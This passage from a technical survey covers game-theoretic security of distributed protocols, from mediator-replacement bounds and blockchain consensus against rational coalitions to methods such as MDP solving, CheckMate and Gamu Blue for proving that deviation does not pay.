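| Private messages only | $n > 3k+3t$ | 10 | Exact, in a bounded number of rounds, whatever the payoffs |
| Known payoffs and a punishment strategy | $n > 2k+3t$ | 8 | Exact, in finite expected time but with no fixed limit |
| Broadcast, so that everyone hears the same message | $n > 2k+2t$ | 7 | Small error |
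| Cryptography | $n > k+3t$ | 6 | Small error, in a time that depends on the payoffs |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | $n > k+t$ | 4 | Small error, in a time that depends on the payoffs |

A small error means that deviators can gain at most a small amount ε, which the designer chooses. In the last two rows, the protocol takes longer when ε is smaller, unless there is a punishment strategy. For each of the first four rows, Abraham and colleagues prove that the row's tools are not enough for some games with fewer agents. Other games may need fewer agents than the table lists.

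The protocols behind the results in the table use secure multiparty computation, in which agents split their private information into shares and compute with them. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson showed in 1988 that agents can compute any function this way if fewer than a third of them are malicious. Counting the rational deviators as malicious too gives $n > 3(k+t)$.

The factor of three comes from reconstructing the secret from the shares. Let $d = k+t$ be the number of deviators. The polynomial must have degree at least $d$, or the deviators could recover the secret from their own shares. When everyone reveals their shares, up to $d$ of them may be false, so the true polynomial fits at least $n-d$. If a wrong polynomial also fitted $n-d$ shares, the two would agree on at least $n-2d$ of them. But two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree on at most $d$ points, so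 this cannot happen if $n-2d > d$, that is, if $n > 3d$.

With a punishment strategy, the agents only have to detect the rational deviators' lies, not correct them. They accept a polynomial if it fits all but $t$ of the shares, and otherwise they punish. The Byzantine agents cannot trigger the punishment on their own, because they hold only $t$ shares. A wrong polynomial would have to fit at least $n-t-(k+t)$ honest shares, which is impossible if $n-t-(k+t) > k+t$, or equivalently $n > 2k+3t$.

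The lower bound of $3k+3t$ comes from the soldiers' problem. Suppose one of three soldiers (the general, Ann and Ben) is a traitor. Ann hears "attack" from the general, but Ben tells her that the general told him "retreat". She cannot tell which of them is lying. Researchers already knew that soldiers cannot reliably agree if a third or more of them are traitors, so messages cannot always replace a mediator, who would solve the problem. The soldiers' problem assumes that some soldiers are traitors, whereas agents in a game choose whether to deviate. To turn the result into one about games, Abraham and colleagues therefore constructed payoffs that make it profitable to act like a traitor exactly when agreement would fail. Broadcast helps because it prevents the general from telling Ann and Ben different things, and signatures help because they let Ann check what Ben passes on.

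The last-round problem also arises for ordinary Nash equilibrium. Suppose three agents are trying to learn the bit in the example above, using a protocol that always ends by some fixed round. In some round everybody becomes certain of the bit, although one agent, say Ann, may have been unsure before it. Another agent, say Cal, can then start sending what he would have sent if his share had been different. He still receives enough in that round to learn the bit himself, so the threat of punishment no longer deters him. Ann sometimes names the wrong bit as a result, and Cal gets 2 instead of 1. This is why the second row of the table has no fixed time limit. It also means that a bounded-round protocol for three players that Ben-Porath published in 2003 cannot work in general.

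A robust equilibrium can still depend on threats that agents would not want to carry out. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) therefore studies equilibria in which agents also respond optimally after a deviation, given reasonable beliefs about what happened. Without Byzantine agents, $n > 3k$ is enough to replace a mediator in these equilibria too.

All these protocols require the agents to trust something. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the agents must trust their private channels, or the directory of public keys, instead of a mediator. They think people who form changing groups on the internet may find this easier than agreeing on a mediator.

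### Unpredictable delays

The table applies when messages arrive on time, so that everyone notices when an agent fails to send one. On an asynchronous network, every message arrives eventually, but the delay has no limit. An agent who hears nothing from Ben cannot tell whether Ben is deviating or his message is late.

This raises the number of agents needed. If $d$ deviators may never send their shares, the others can wait for only $n-d$ shares. The missing shares may belong to honest agents with slow connections, so up to $d$ of the shares that arrive may still be false. The earlier count must therefore hold for $n-d$ shares instead of $n$, so $n-d > 3d$, or $n > 4d$. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) proves that $n > 4k+4t$ is enough, and *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves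 that no smaller number is enough in general. If the agents accept a small error, $n > 3k+3t$ is enough.

Since nobody can assign probabilities to the delays, these protocols must be robust for every order in which messages can arrive. The agents may also wait for each other forever. In one version of the model, each agent leaves instructions, much like a will, which an executor carries out if the conversation never ends. If the payoffs are known and the instructions contain a punishment strategy, deviators have a reason to keep communicating. The requirement then falls to $n > 3k+4t$, or to $n > 2k+3t$ if a small error is allowed.

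Halpern and Teague conjectured that rational secret sharing is impossible on such networks. The later theorems don't settle the conjecture, because they don't require equilibria to survive the deletion of weakly dominated strategies.

### Paying members to betray a coalition

The members of a blockchain must agree on each new block, a task known as consensus. If a coalition can make two groups of honest members accept different blocks, it can double-spend. Much of this research assumes that messages arrive within an unknown time limit. Under that assumption, no protocol can guarantee consensus if a third or more of the members are Byzantine.

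*TRAP* withstands somewhat larger coalitions if enough of their members are rational. It requires

$$n > \tfrac32 k + 3t \quad\text{and}\quad n > 2(k+t).$$

Suppose that of ten members, six are honest, two are rational and two are Byzantine, and a decision needs seven signatures. If messages between the honest members are slow, a coalition of the other four can split them into two groups of three and sign a different block with each group, since 3 + 4 = 7.

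TRAP makes this first decision provisional and tempts the rational members to expose the others before it becomes final.

1. Every member pays a deposit $L$ in advance.
2. The members sign a provisional decision. If two groups reach different decisions, at least 7 + 7 − 10 = 4 members must have signed both, and their signatures prove it.
3. Each member then publishes an encrypted message that contains either the provisional decision or proof of the fraud. Members reveal the keys only after enough of these messages have arrived.
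4. If a message contains valid proof, the protocol resolves the disagreement. The member who exposed it gets a reward of three deposits, and the other three culprits lose theirs. If several members submitted proof, a random draw decides who gets the reward, and the others lose their deposits like the rest of the coalition.

The encryption protects the traitor. Without it, the Byzantine members could watch for a betrayal and then claim the reward themselves, and this threat might keep the rational members loyal to the coalition.

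One traitor is enough in this example, because each group then has only six signatures. If the two rational members split a total gain of $G$ from the disagreement, each gets $G/2$. Betrayal pays $3L$, so it is more attractive if $L$ is greater than $G/6$. Deposits this small are enough because the reward combines three of them, whereas a fine of one deposit would not deter a member who expects to gain $G/2$. The coalition cannot profit by exposing itself, because its own deposits fund the reward.

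In general, stopping the disagreement takes $m$ traitors, who each have a chance of $1/m$ of winning the reward. If $t_0$ is the largest whole number below $n/3$ and the reward is $t_0$ deposits, betrayal pays when

$$L > \frac{m\,G}{k\,(t_0-m+1)}.$$

*TRAP* also proves that coalitions of a third or more cannot be stopped unless their members have some incentive to betray them. The calculation assumes a known limit on $G$. Rational members may want to profit from a disagreement but otherwise want the protocol to succeed, and Byzantine members give up their share of the loot to recruit them. An attacker who bets against the currency, as Ford and Böhme describe, could also offer her accomplices some of the profit from that bet, so $G$ would have to include it.

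Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh (2026), in *SNARE*, which they describe as work in progress, apply the idea to protocols with $5f+1$ members that need $4f+1$ votes for a decision. Such protocols are fast but usually withstand only $f$ Byzantine members, about 20 percent. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh add a round in which every member sends its provisional decision to all the others and waits for $4f+1$ that match. Two conflicting sets of this size must have at least

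$$2(4f+1)-(5f+1) = 3f+1$$

members in common. A coalition of up to $3f$, about 60 percent, therefore cannot cause a disagreement, however much it would gain, and no deposits are needed. However, it could still bring the protocol to a halt by staying silent. So at most $f$ members may be fully Byzantine, and the rest of the coalition must be willing to take part.

Deposits and rewards raise the limit to about 73 percent. With 101 members and blocks worth up to \$10 million each, every member has to deposit about \$11,500 to protect against a coalition of 65, of whom 45 are rational. Against a coalition of 74, the deposit rises to about \$48,000, partly because a coalition of that size can spend the same coins three times. The deposits are small because a disagreement exposes at least 61 culprits, and the reward is worth 60 deposits.

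These figures are less well established than the result for 60 percent. A coalition of 65 fails only if three members betray it. The proof shows that betrayal is a member's best choice if she expects two others to do the same, but not what she should do if she expects the others to stay loyal. The draft is also inconsistent about how many members may be Byzantine. One lemma requires fewer than $2f/3$, or at most 13 of the 101, but other passages call this condition redundant, and the deposit figures assume 20.

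Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh also argue that neither of TRAP's two conditions is necessary. By slightly changing how the protocol checks claims to the reward, they raise its limit from half of the members to five ninths.

### Crashes and costly messages

Rational members can prevent consensus even if the faulty members only crash. A member who crashes stops sending messages, and ordinary consensus protocols tolerate this as long as fewer than half of the members crash. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) shows that a protocol which tolerates as many crashes as possible cannot tolerate a single rational member who would profit from a disagreement. More generally, unless the protocol rewards betrayal, consensus is impossible if $k+2t \ge n$, where $t$ is now the number of members who may crash.

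Suppose there are five members and two may crash, so any three must be able to decide without the others. Messages are slow between two pairs of members, Ann and Ben in one and Cal and Dora in the other. Eve, the fifth member, is rational, and she supports one decision with Ann and Ben and a different one with Cal and Dora. Counting Eve, each pair has the three members needed to decide and cannot tell whether the other pair has crashed, so the two pairs reach different decisions.

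Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also prove that a protocol robust against $k$ rational and $t$ Byzantine members is robust against $k+t$ rational members and $t$ who may crash. They cite Bei and co-authors, who showed that even in networks without unpredictable delays, no protocol tolerates two colluding rational members and one crash if colluders can exchange extra messages after every round.

All the positive results in this section assume that messages are free. Otherwise, the impossibility theorem by Wong and colleagues applies. Some researchers have studied consensus among rational members who want to save on messages and computation, but Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli point out that this work leaves out what members could gain by causing a disagreement. Their own model treats messages and computation as free.

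## Methods for proving that deviation does not pay

To prove that honest play is an equilibrium, one has to show that no agent can gain by switching to another strategy. There are usually too many strategies to check one by one. For example, an agent who makes ten yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 strategies. Researchers either find an argument that covers many strategies at once or use a computer to search through them.

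### One change at a time

In a finite game where agents move in turn and see every earlier move, a strategy profile is subgame perfect exactly when no agent can gain, at any point in the game, by changing one action and then returning to the profile. For an agent with ten decisions and two actions at each, the analyst can therefore check ten single changes instead of 1,024 plans. To see why this is enough, suppose honest play passes this test and an agent deviates from it at several points. The last deviation is a single change, which gains nothing, so the agent does at least as well by being honest there. Repeating the argument for each earlier deviation leads back to fully honest play without ever lowering the agent's payoff, so the longer deviation was not profitable.

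Proofs about networks need more care, because agents do not see everything and the game may have no fixed end. *Distributed MIS Algorithms for Rational Agents using Games* (Salevemula and Pai, 2025) deals with this by bounding what an agent could earn from every point she might reach in the game. The agents must choose a maximal independent set, which is a set of computers on a network that contains no two neighbours and cannot be enlarged without including some. Radio transmitters that interfere with their neighbours could use such a set to decide which of them broadcast.

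Every owner wants her computer in the set. She gets a positive payoff if it joins and no neighbour does. She gets zero if it stays out next to a neighbour that joined, or if her computer or a neighbouring one aborts. An invalid result, such as two neighbours both joining, gives the owners involved a payoff of negative infinity. Decisions are final and visible to neighbours.

The usual algorithms fail when the computers' owners are selfish. In one, each computer draws a random number and joins if its number is lower than all its neighbours', so an owner would always report zero. Fixed identity numbers prevent this, but an owner whose neighbour has the lowest number then knows that she can never join and has no reason to take part.

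Salevemula and Pai use rock-paper-scissors instead.

1. Each undecided computer plays one game with every undecided neighbour and picks each move at random. A missing or invalid move loses to a valid one.
2. A computer that wins all its games joins the set.
3. Its neighbours stay out, and the remaining computers play again.

If a neighbour cheats, by sending no valid move or by joining without having won, the victim joins or aborts rather than staying out. Either way, the cheater gets at most zero.

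Suppose Ann considers deviating at some point, and everyone else follows the algorithm from then on. Honest play gives her a payoff of at least zero, because under the algorithm she joins only when no neighbour will, and stays out only after a neighbour has joined. There are three cases.

- A neighbour has already joined or aborted. Ann can't get more than zero, so she can't improve on honest play.
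- Ann has already cheated an undecided neighbour. She can't get more than zero here either.
- Neither has happened. If she now deviates in a way that a neighbour can detect, she gets at most zero. She could also play rock more often than she should, which nobody can detect because any sequence of moves might occur by chance. But against a random opponent, every move wins, ties and loses with probability one third, so this gains her nothing. Quitting early may also go unnoticed, but it gives her at most zero.

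Honest play is therefore optimal from every point, whatever Ann believes about the parts of the network she can't see. The proof covers networks of any size, which checking examples by computer could not do.

It relies on both players moving at once, since Ann would win every game if she could see Ben's move first. It also relies on a tie. Once a cheater has joined, her neighbour gets zero whether he stays out or aborts, so he loses nothing by carrying out his threat to abort. But an owner who even slightly prefers a finished set would not abort.

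The proof also doesn't cover joint deviations. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are all neighbours, so that exactly one of them can join. If all are honest, each joins with probability 1/3, so Ann and Ben have a combined probability of 2/3. Suppose instead that Ben always plays rock against Ann and she always plays paper against him. In each round, Ann then needs only to beat Cal, which happens with probability 1/3, while Cal has to beat both of them, which happens with probability 1/9. Ann therefore joins with probability 3/4. If she shares her winnings with Ben, both gain, and Cal can't prove that anything is wrong.

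### Computing the best attack

When a protocol is too intricate for such an argument, an analyst can assume that everyone else plays honestly and use a computer to find the deviator's best reply. The deviator then faces a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the payoff for each action, and the probability that it leads to each next state. These probabilities include the effects of the other participants' behaviour.

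Suppose Ann enters data for a company. Careful work is worth 2 a day to her and careless work 3. Ben checks some of her work and reports any carelessness he finds. On a day when she is careless, he catches her with probability 1/4. If he does, the company suspends her without pay for the next three days. There are four states: working, and suspended with three, two or one days left.

Let $g$ be the highest average payoff she can achieve, and let $h(s)$ measure how much better or worse off she is for starting in state $s$. A solver looks for numbers that satisfy

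$$g + h(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') \Big]$$

in every state, where $r(s,a)$ is the payoff from action $a$ and $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state.

To test whether careful work is optimal, set $g = 2$ and $h = 0$ for the working state. She loses 2 for each day of suspension, so $h$ is −2, −4 or −6 when she has one, two or three days left. On the right-hand side, careful work gives 2 and careless work gives only 3 + ¼ × (−6) = 1.5, so the equation holds and careful work is optimal. If the suspension lasted only one day, careless work would give 3 + ¼ × (−2) = 2.5, and she should deviate. She would then work four days in five and average 2.4 a day.

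The equation covers all of Ann's plans, including those that depend on her whole history. On any day, her payoff is at most $g$ plus today's $h$ minus the expected value of tomorrow's $h$. Adding these bounds over many days cancels every $h$ term except the first and the last, so her long-run average payoff can't exceed $g$.

Sapirshtein and colleagues used this approach to find the best deviation in Bitcoin. The approach needs an average, but a miner's share of the chain is a ratio, so they first convert the problem. They set a target share $\rho$ and score each of Ann's blocks in the chain as $1-\rho$ and each of the others' as $-\rho$. Ann can beat the target exactly when some strategy has a positive average score. With 40 percent of the mining power, selfish mining puts about 34 of Ann's blocks and 36 of the others' in the chain for every 100 found. The total score is 0.55 × 34 − 0.45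 × 36 = 2.5 for a target of 45 percent and −1 for a target of 50 percent, so this strategy earns a share between the two. A solver applies the same test to the best possible strategy and narrows the range until it is as small as required. Since a secret branch can be arbitrarily long, the computation has to cap its length, which adds a small error.

The result bounds what one deviator can gain while everyone else is honest. Ben's checks are part of Ann's environment, and hers may be part of his. If they agree not to report each other, both can be careless every day and earn 3. Calculating Ann's and Ben's gains separately would not reveal this.

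A coalition that acts as one can be analysed as a single deviator with more actions. *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) uses this reduction for honest strategies that depend only on the current state. But each coalition needs its own calculation, and 20 agents can form more than a million coalitions. If two agents deviate independently, each one's best plan depends on the other's, so the analyst must still solve a game.

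### Searching for attacks by learning

Large protocols can have too many states for an exact solution to be practical. An alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program plays the protocol many times in simulation and gradually favours the actions that led to higher payoffs. SquirRL, a tool that Charlie Hou and co-authors introduced in 2019, uses this method to search for attacks on blockchain reward schemes.

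If the search finds a profitable strategy, anyone can run that strategy and confirm the profit, so honest play is not an equilibrium of the simulated game. Honest play may still be vulnerable if the search finds nothing, because a proof of security needs an upper bound on the best attack's profit and a learned strategy gives only a lower bound. Suppose an attack is profitable only after ten unusual moves in a row, and the program tries each of them one time in ten. It would complete the sequence about once in ten billion attempts. Until then, every partial attempt appears unprofitable, and the program learns to avoid it.

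### A game between the designer and the attacker

An attacker on a cryptographic protocol can send any message that a computer can produce in reasonable time, so there are too many possible attacks to check one by one. Cryptographers instead compare the protocol with an ideal system in which a trusted party performs the same task. The protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, a program called a simulator can produce the same effects in the ideal system, so that no outside observer can tell the two apart. An attacker can therefore do no more harm in the protocol than in the ideal system.

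Garay, Katz and colleagues added incentives to this method in *Rational Protocol Design* (2013). They study a game between a protocol designer and an attacker. The designer first chooses a protocol, which honest participants follow. The attacker sees the protocol and chooses an attack, which may include taking control of some participants. In the original version of the game, the designer loses whatever the attacker gains.

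An attack on a real protocol is hard to value directly because information may leak in many forms. Garay and colleagues therefore assign payoffs to events in the ideal system.

1. Weaken the ideal system so that the simulator can commit specified breaches. For example, it may learn something private or replace a participant's output.
2. Give each breach a value to the attacker, and give each participant she corrupts a cost.
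3. Find the breaches that the simulator has to commit to reproduce the attack. The attacker's payoff is their expected value minus the cost of corruption.

If the event $E_i$ is worth $\gamma_i$, the payoff of attack $A$ on protocol $\Pi$ is

$$u(\Pi, A) = \sup_{Z}\; \inf_{S}\; \sum_i \gamma_i \Pr[E_i],$$

where $Z$ ranges over outside environments and $S$ over simulators that reproduce the attack. The formula uses the cheapest simulator because a clumsy one might commit breaches that the attack did not require. It uses the most favourable environment for the attacker as a precaution. A protocol is attack-payoff secure if the best attack on it earns no more, up to a negligible error, than the best attack on the ideal system.

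Suppose nine people use a protocol to compute a result from their private data. The protocol is fully secure if fewer than half of them are corrupt and still gives correct results otherwise. An attacker's payoff falls by 1 for each person she corrupts and rises by 4.5 if she violates the participants' privacy. If she corrupts four people, she loses 4 and learns nothing she shouldn't. If she corrupts five, her payoff is 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. She does best by corrupting nobody, so the protocol is attack-payoff secure even though five corrupt participants could break its privacy. This result assumes that she chooses whom to corrupt before the protocol starts.

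The same payoffs can rank protocols when none is secure. In one example, two parties compute a result together. An attacker loses 1 by corrupting one of them, gains 4 by breaking privacy and gains 3 by falsifying the output. A corrupt party can often take the result and stop before the other party gets it. To reproduce this in the ideal system, the simulator has to either read the result illicitly or replace the honest party's output. It does the latter, because that breach is worth only 3 to the attacker. Garay and colleagues have the parties compute two shares of the result, each useless alone, and choose at random who receives the other's share first. The attacker then succeeds only half the time and has an expected payoff of 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. For some functions, no protocol can make this payoff lower.

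One attacker controls all the corrupt participants, so the method covers collusion automatically. Garay and colleagues also prove that a designer can analyse a protocol with an idealised component, such as a perfectly secure channel, and later replace that component with a cryptographically secure one without noticeably raising the attacker's payoff. They argue that earlier models of rational cryptography did not support this substitution.

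#### Application to Bitcoin

Badertscher, Garay and colleagues (2018), in *But Why Does It Work?*, apply the method to Bitcoin. Their ideal system is a shared ledger, and the event that pays is the permanent addition of a block to it. If a block earns $b$ coins, a coin sells for $R$ dollars, and finding the block took $q$ attempts at a cost of $c$ each, the payoff is

$$bR - qc.$$

A miner who receives 3 coins worth \$50,000 each and has costs of \$100,000 gains \$50,000. If each coin is worth \$30,000, she loses \$10,000 and would rather stop mining. The designer also earns money from honest miners' blocks but cares about keeping the ledger free of forks, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

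One analysis of Bitcoin proves that if every block earns the same reward, no coalition gains by deviating while the others follow the protocol. This holds for any exchange rate, even for coalitions with most of the computing power. If mining is profitable, honest miners also want to keep mining. The analysis offers these results as a possible explanation for why nobody has broken Bitcoin even though large mining pools could join forces.

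The result is compatible with the theorem on selfish mining because the two models measure different things. Badertscher and colleagues hold the difficulty of the puzzle fixed. Selfish mining is profitable only once the difficulty falls, so in their model a miner earns nothing from destroying other miners' blocks. They leave variable difficulty to future work, so their theorem can't explain why miners don't attack the real system.

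The theorem still holds with transaction fees if users supply enough transactions with the highest permitted fee to fill every block up to its maximum reward. If a few transactions carry much higher fees than the rest, a coalition with two thirds of the power could put them in two competing branches and keep extending both until it had profited from each. Badertscher and colleagues suggest fixing the total fees allowed per block so that no block is much more tempting than another.

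They also assume that miners are not users, which excludes double-spending by miners. *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks* (Badertscher, Lu and Zikas, 2021) covers majority attacks, introducing them with the example of a customer who sells coins to an exchange for dollars.

#### When the payoffs are unknown

The designer has to know the attacker's payoffs, or at least bounds on them. *On Defendability of Security Properties* (Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor, 2014) shows that, for Nash equilibrium and many other solution concepts, a protocol meets its goal under all possible payoffs only if it meets the goal however people behave. Requiring honest behaviour for all payoffs therefore removes the benefit of assuming rationality. For Nash equilibrium, this is because if some combination of strategies violates the goal, there are payoffs under which everyone likes that combination best,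 which makes it an equilibrium.

Jamroga and colleagues instead assume that certain participants, called defenders, prefer every outcome that meets the goal to every outcome that doesn't. Even then, some equilibria may not meet the goal. Suppose Ann and Ben both want a contract that takes effect only if both sign. If each gets 1 when both sign and 0 otherwise, they are also in equilibrium when neither signs, because neither would gain by signing alone.

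### Two tests on a payment channel

Rain and colleagues test payment channels for two properties, which they call weak immunity and practicality. A strategy profile is weakly immune if everyone who follows it receives a payoff of at least zero, whatever the others do. It is practical if rational players would follow it, and the formal definition depends on whether they move simultaneously or in turn.

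In the crude closing model from the start of the report, Ann and Ben each make one choice at the same time. Each can close unilaterally (U), cooperate (C), or ignore the matter (I). The payoffs are as follows, with Ann's first.

| | Ben: U | Ben: C | Ben: I |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: U** | ½, ½ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann: C** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Ann: I** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

Weak immunity depends on the worst payoff in each of Ann's rows, which is 0 for U and −1 for both C and I. The game is symmetric, so Ben's worst payoffs are the same, and only (U,U) is weakly immune.

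The model has three Nash equilibria without randomisation: (C,C), (U,I) and (I,U). In a simultaneous game, a profile is practical if it is still a Nash equilibrium after iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. For Ann, C weakly dominates I because it is never worse and is better when Ben plays C, so strategy I is deleted. The same is true for Ben. In the remaining game, C gives Ann 1 whatever Ben does, while U gives her ½ or 0, so U is deleted too. Rain and colleagues overlook this last deletion but also conclude that only (C,C) is practical.

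So no profile passes both tests, but this conflict comes from the model's simplicity. In Rain and colleagues' sequential model, Ann can close the channel herself if Ben ignores her proposal. A player's payoff is the money she receives minus the money she is due, plus a small benefit α for closing the channel and minus a smaller penalty ε if she has to wait for her coins. Ann gets α if Ben signs and α − ε if he ignores her and she closes alone. Since α − ε is still positive, cooperation no longer exposes her to a loss when he is silent.

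Unlike the simultaneous model, the sequential model also lets either party publish an outdated balance, so the fee a victim pays to punish cheating matters. Suppose the fee is 2 and each party starts with 5 coins in the channel. As Ann pays Ben, her balance falls to 3, then 1.8, then 1. The table ignores α and ε.

| Latest balance (Ann, Ben) | Balance Ann publishes | Ben's result if he punishes | Ben's result if he does nothing | Outcome |
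|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 5, 5 | +1 | −2 | He punishes and Ann loses 3 |
| 1.8, 8.2 | 3, 7 | −0.2 | −1.2 | He punishes and Ann loses 1.8 |
| 1, 9 | 1.8, 8.2 | −1 | −0.8 | He does nothing and Ann gains 0.8 |

When Ann has 1.8 coins left, cheating would cost her money but would also cost Ben a little, so honest closing already fails to be weakly immune. When she has 1 coin left, she would profit from cheating, and honest closing is not practical either. Rain and colleagues advise users never to let the other party's balance fall below the fee.

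The two honest ways of closing pass both tests if each balance is at least as large as the fee and nobody makes further payments once closing has begun. They are also collusion resilient, which in a two-player game only requires a Nash equilibrium.

Weak immunity can be too strict. When Ann sends a payment through intermediaries, she has to lock her coins first. In a griefing attack, an intermediary then does nothing, and she cannot use the coins for a while. Honest routing is therefore not weakly immune, even though she gets all her coins back. A version called weaker immunity ignores such very small losses.

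### Automated proofs

Checking these properties by hand is tedious, and a person can easily miss a branch. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (Rain, Brugger and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that checks them automatically. The user supplies a finite game tree, one or more honest histories, and any known restrictions on the payoffs. The payoffs can contain symbols, such as $f$ for a fee, so one proof can cover every fee. The user can also mark a symbol as infinitesimal, or smaller than any ordinary amount of money.

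CheckMate tests each honest history for weak immunity, weaker immunity, collusion resilience and practicality. In a sequential game, practicality means subgame perfection.

1. Represent each action by a variable that is true if the strategy selects that action.
2. Write a formula which requires exactly one action at every turn, choices that lead to the honest history, and the desired property for all permitted values of the symbols.
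3. Give the formula to Z3, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetical conditions can hold together. If they can, the solution is a strategy with the property.
4. If they can't, find out whether the answer depends on a comparison between payoffs, such as whether a balance exceeds the fee. If so, split the problem into the two cases and try each separately.
5. If a case fails and no further split would help, the property does not hold. On request, CheckMate lists the actions that cause the failure and the weakest extra condition that would prevent it.

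Splitting matters because the right strategy may depend on the numbers, as it does when Ben decides whether to punish an outdated balance.

One of the paper's small examples, here with Ann and Ben as the players, shows the procedure. The number $a$ is positive, and $b$ can be any number.

```
Ann
├── left .................. Ann a − 1, Ben a
└── right → Ben
            ├── left ...... Ann a − 2, Ben b
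            └── right ..... Ann b, Ben a
```

Suppose the honest history is that Ann goes right and Ben goes left. To test weak immunity, CheckMate first splits into the cases $b \ge 0$ and $b < 0$, then checks whether $a \ge 2$. If $b \ge 0$ and $a \ge 2$, honest players can't lose. If $b \ge 0$ and $a < 2$, Ben can harm Ann by going left, so the history is not weakly immune. CheckMate reports this move as the counterexample, and gives $a \ge 2$ together with $b \ge 0$ as the weakest condition that would make the history weakly immune.

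No such condition can make the history practical. If Ann expects Ben to go left, she gets $a-1$ by going left and $a-2$ by going right, so she always prefers left. A designer would have to change the game itself.

In a five-player model of Lightning's routing, CheckMate finds that honest routing is practical but not collusion resilient, because of the wormhole attack, and that no restriction on the payoffs would make it secure.

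Rain and colleagues tested the program on 15 games using a 12-core desktop processor. The table gives some of the times for checking all four properties.

| Game | Players | Nodes in the tree | Time in seconds | Time with the earlier prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market entry | 2 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Closing a channel | 2 | 221 | 0.34 | 9.60 |
| Routing, three players | 3 | 21,688 | 6.83 | 242.54 |
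| Routing, unlocking phase | 5 | 36,113 | 10.85 | 478.58 |
| Noughts and crosses, without symmetric positions | 2 | 58,748 | 107.84 | 254.87 |
| Noughts and crosses, full tree | 2 | 549,946 | Over an hour | Over an hour |

The mathematical proof covers only the game tree that someone has drawn, so CheckMate can't find an attack that uses an action missing from the tree. The trees are also finite and contain no chance moves, so the method does not directly apply to Bitcoin mining or the rock-paper-scissors algorithm.

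### Limits on computation

CheckMate does not test all the guarantees in the literature. *Gamu Blue* (Taweel, Yıldız and Küpçü, 2024) provides a program that tests k-resilience, t-immunity and (k,t)-robustness, along with versions of these guarantees that add up a coalition's payoffs. The program takes a table of payoffs and a strategy profile, and tries every coalition and every combination of actions.

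In one example, a client pays three contractors to run the same computation. If all three do the work, each gets 10. If one is lazy, she gets −16.25 and the others get 20 each, partly from her fines. If two are lazy, they get −1.25 each and the third gets 20. So no contractor or pair of contractors can make an honest one worse off. Honest work is still not 2-resilient, because one member of a pair gains if the other is lazy. But the pair's total falls from 20 to 3.75, so they have no reason to arrange this.

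Exhaustive checking soon becomes slow as the game grows. With $n$ players and $S$ strategy profiles, the number of steps can be proportional to $2^n S n$ for resilience and $2^{2n} S^2 n$ for robustness. For ten players with two actions each, these formulas give about 10 million and 11 trillion. The program stops when it finds a violation, so it is slowest when the profile is secure. It considers only strategies without randomisation, because there are infinitely many randomised ones.

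Finding a robust profile can be even harder than checking one. Brenguier studies games in which the players choose actions simultaneously, move to a new state, and continue forever, with payoffs averaged over time. One of his examples is a file server that can hold two connections. In some versions of the program, a client who has just received a file can reconnect immediately and take the next turn from the other client. A designer wants to know whether any client strategies make a given version robust.

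No algorithm can answer this for all such games if strategies may use both memory and randomisation, even for three players and ordinary Nash equilibrium. The problem becomes solvable if strategies depend only on the current state, although Brenguier's algorithm may need an exponential amount of memory. If strategies can use memory but not randomisation, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It can then be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the game, but all known methods can take exponential time. Brenguier requires resilience and immunity separately, which is weaker than the (k,t)-robustness used in most work on mediators.

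### The methods compared

| Method | What the analyst must assume | Deviations covered | What a positive result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by hand, as for independent sets | The payoffs, and that everyone else is honest from then on | Any plan by one agent, from any point | Deviating never pays, on networks of any size |
| Computing the best attack | The others' strategies, all probabilities, and a manageable number of states | Any plan by one agent, or by a coalition that acts as one | An upper limit on the gain, up to numerical error |
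| Learned attack search | A simulation of the protocol | Only strategies that the program happens to try | An attack it finds is real within the simulation; finding none proves nothing |
| Rational protocol design | A value for each breach, and usually that certain cryptographic problems are hard | Any efficient attack by one adversary who controls all corrupt participants | The attacker gains at most a negligible amount more than in the ideal system |
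| CheckMate | A finite game tree without chance moves | Any plan in the tree, by individuals or by coalitions smaller than the whole group | An exact proof for all permitted payoffs |
| Exhaustive checking with Gamu Blue | A table of numerical payoffs | Any plan without randomisation, by rational coalitions and Byzantine groups | An exact result for those payoffs |
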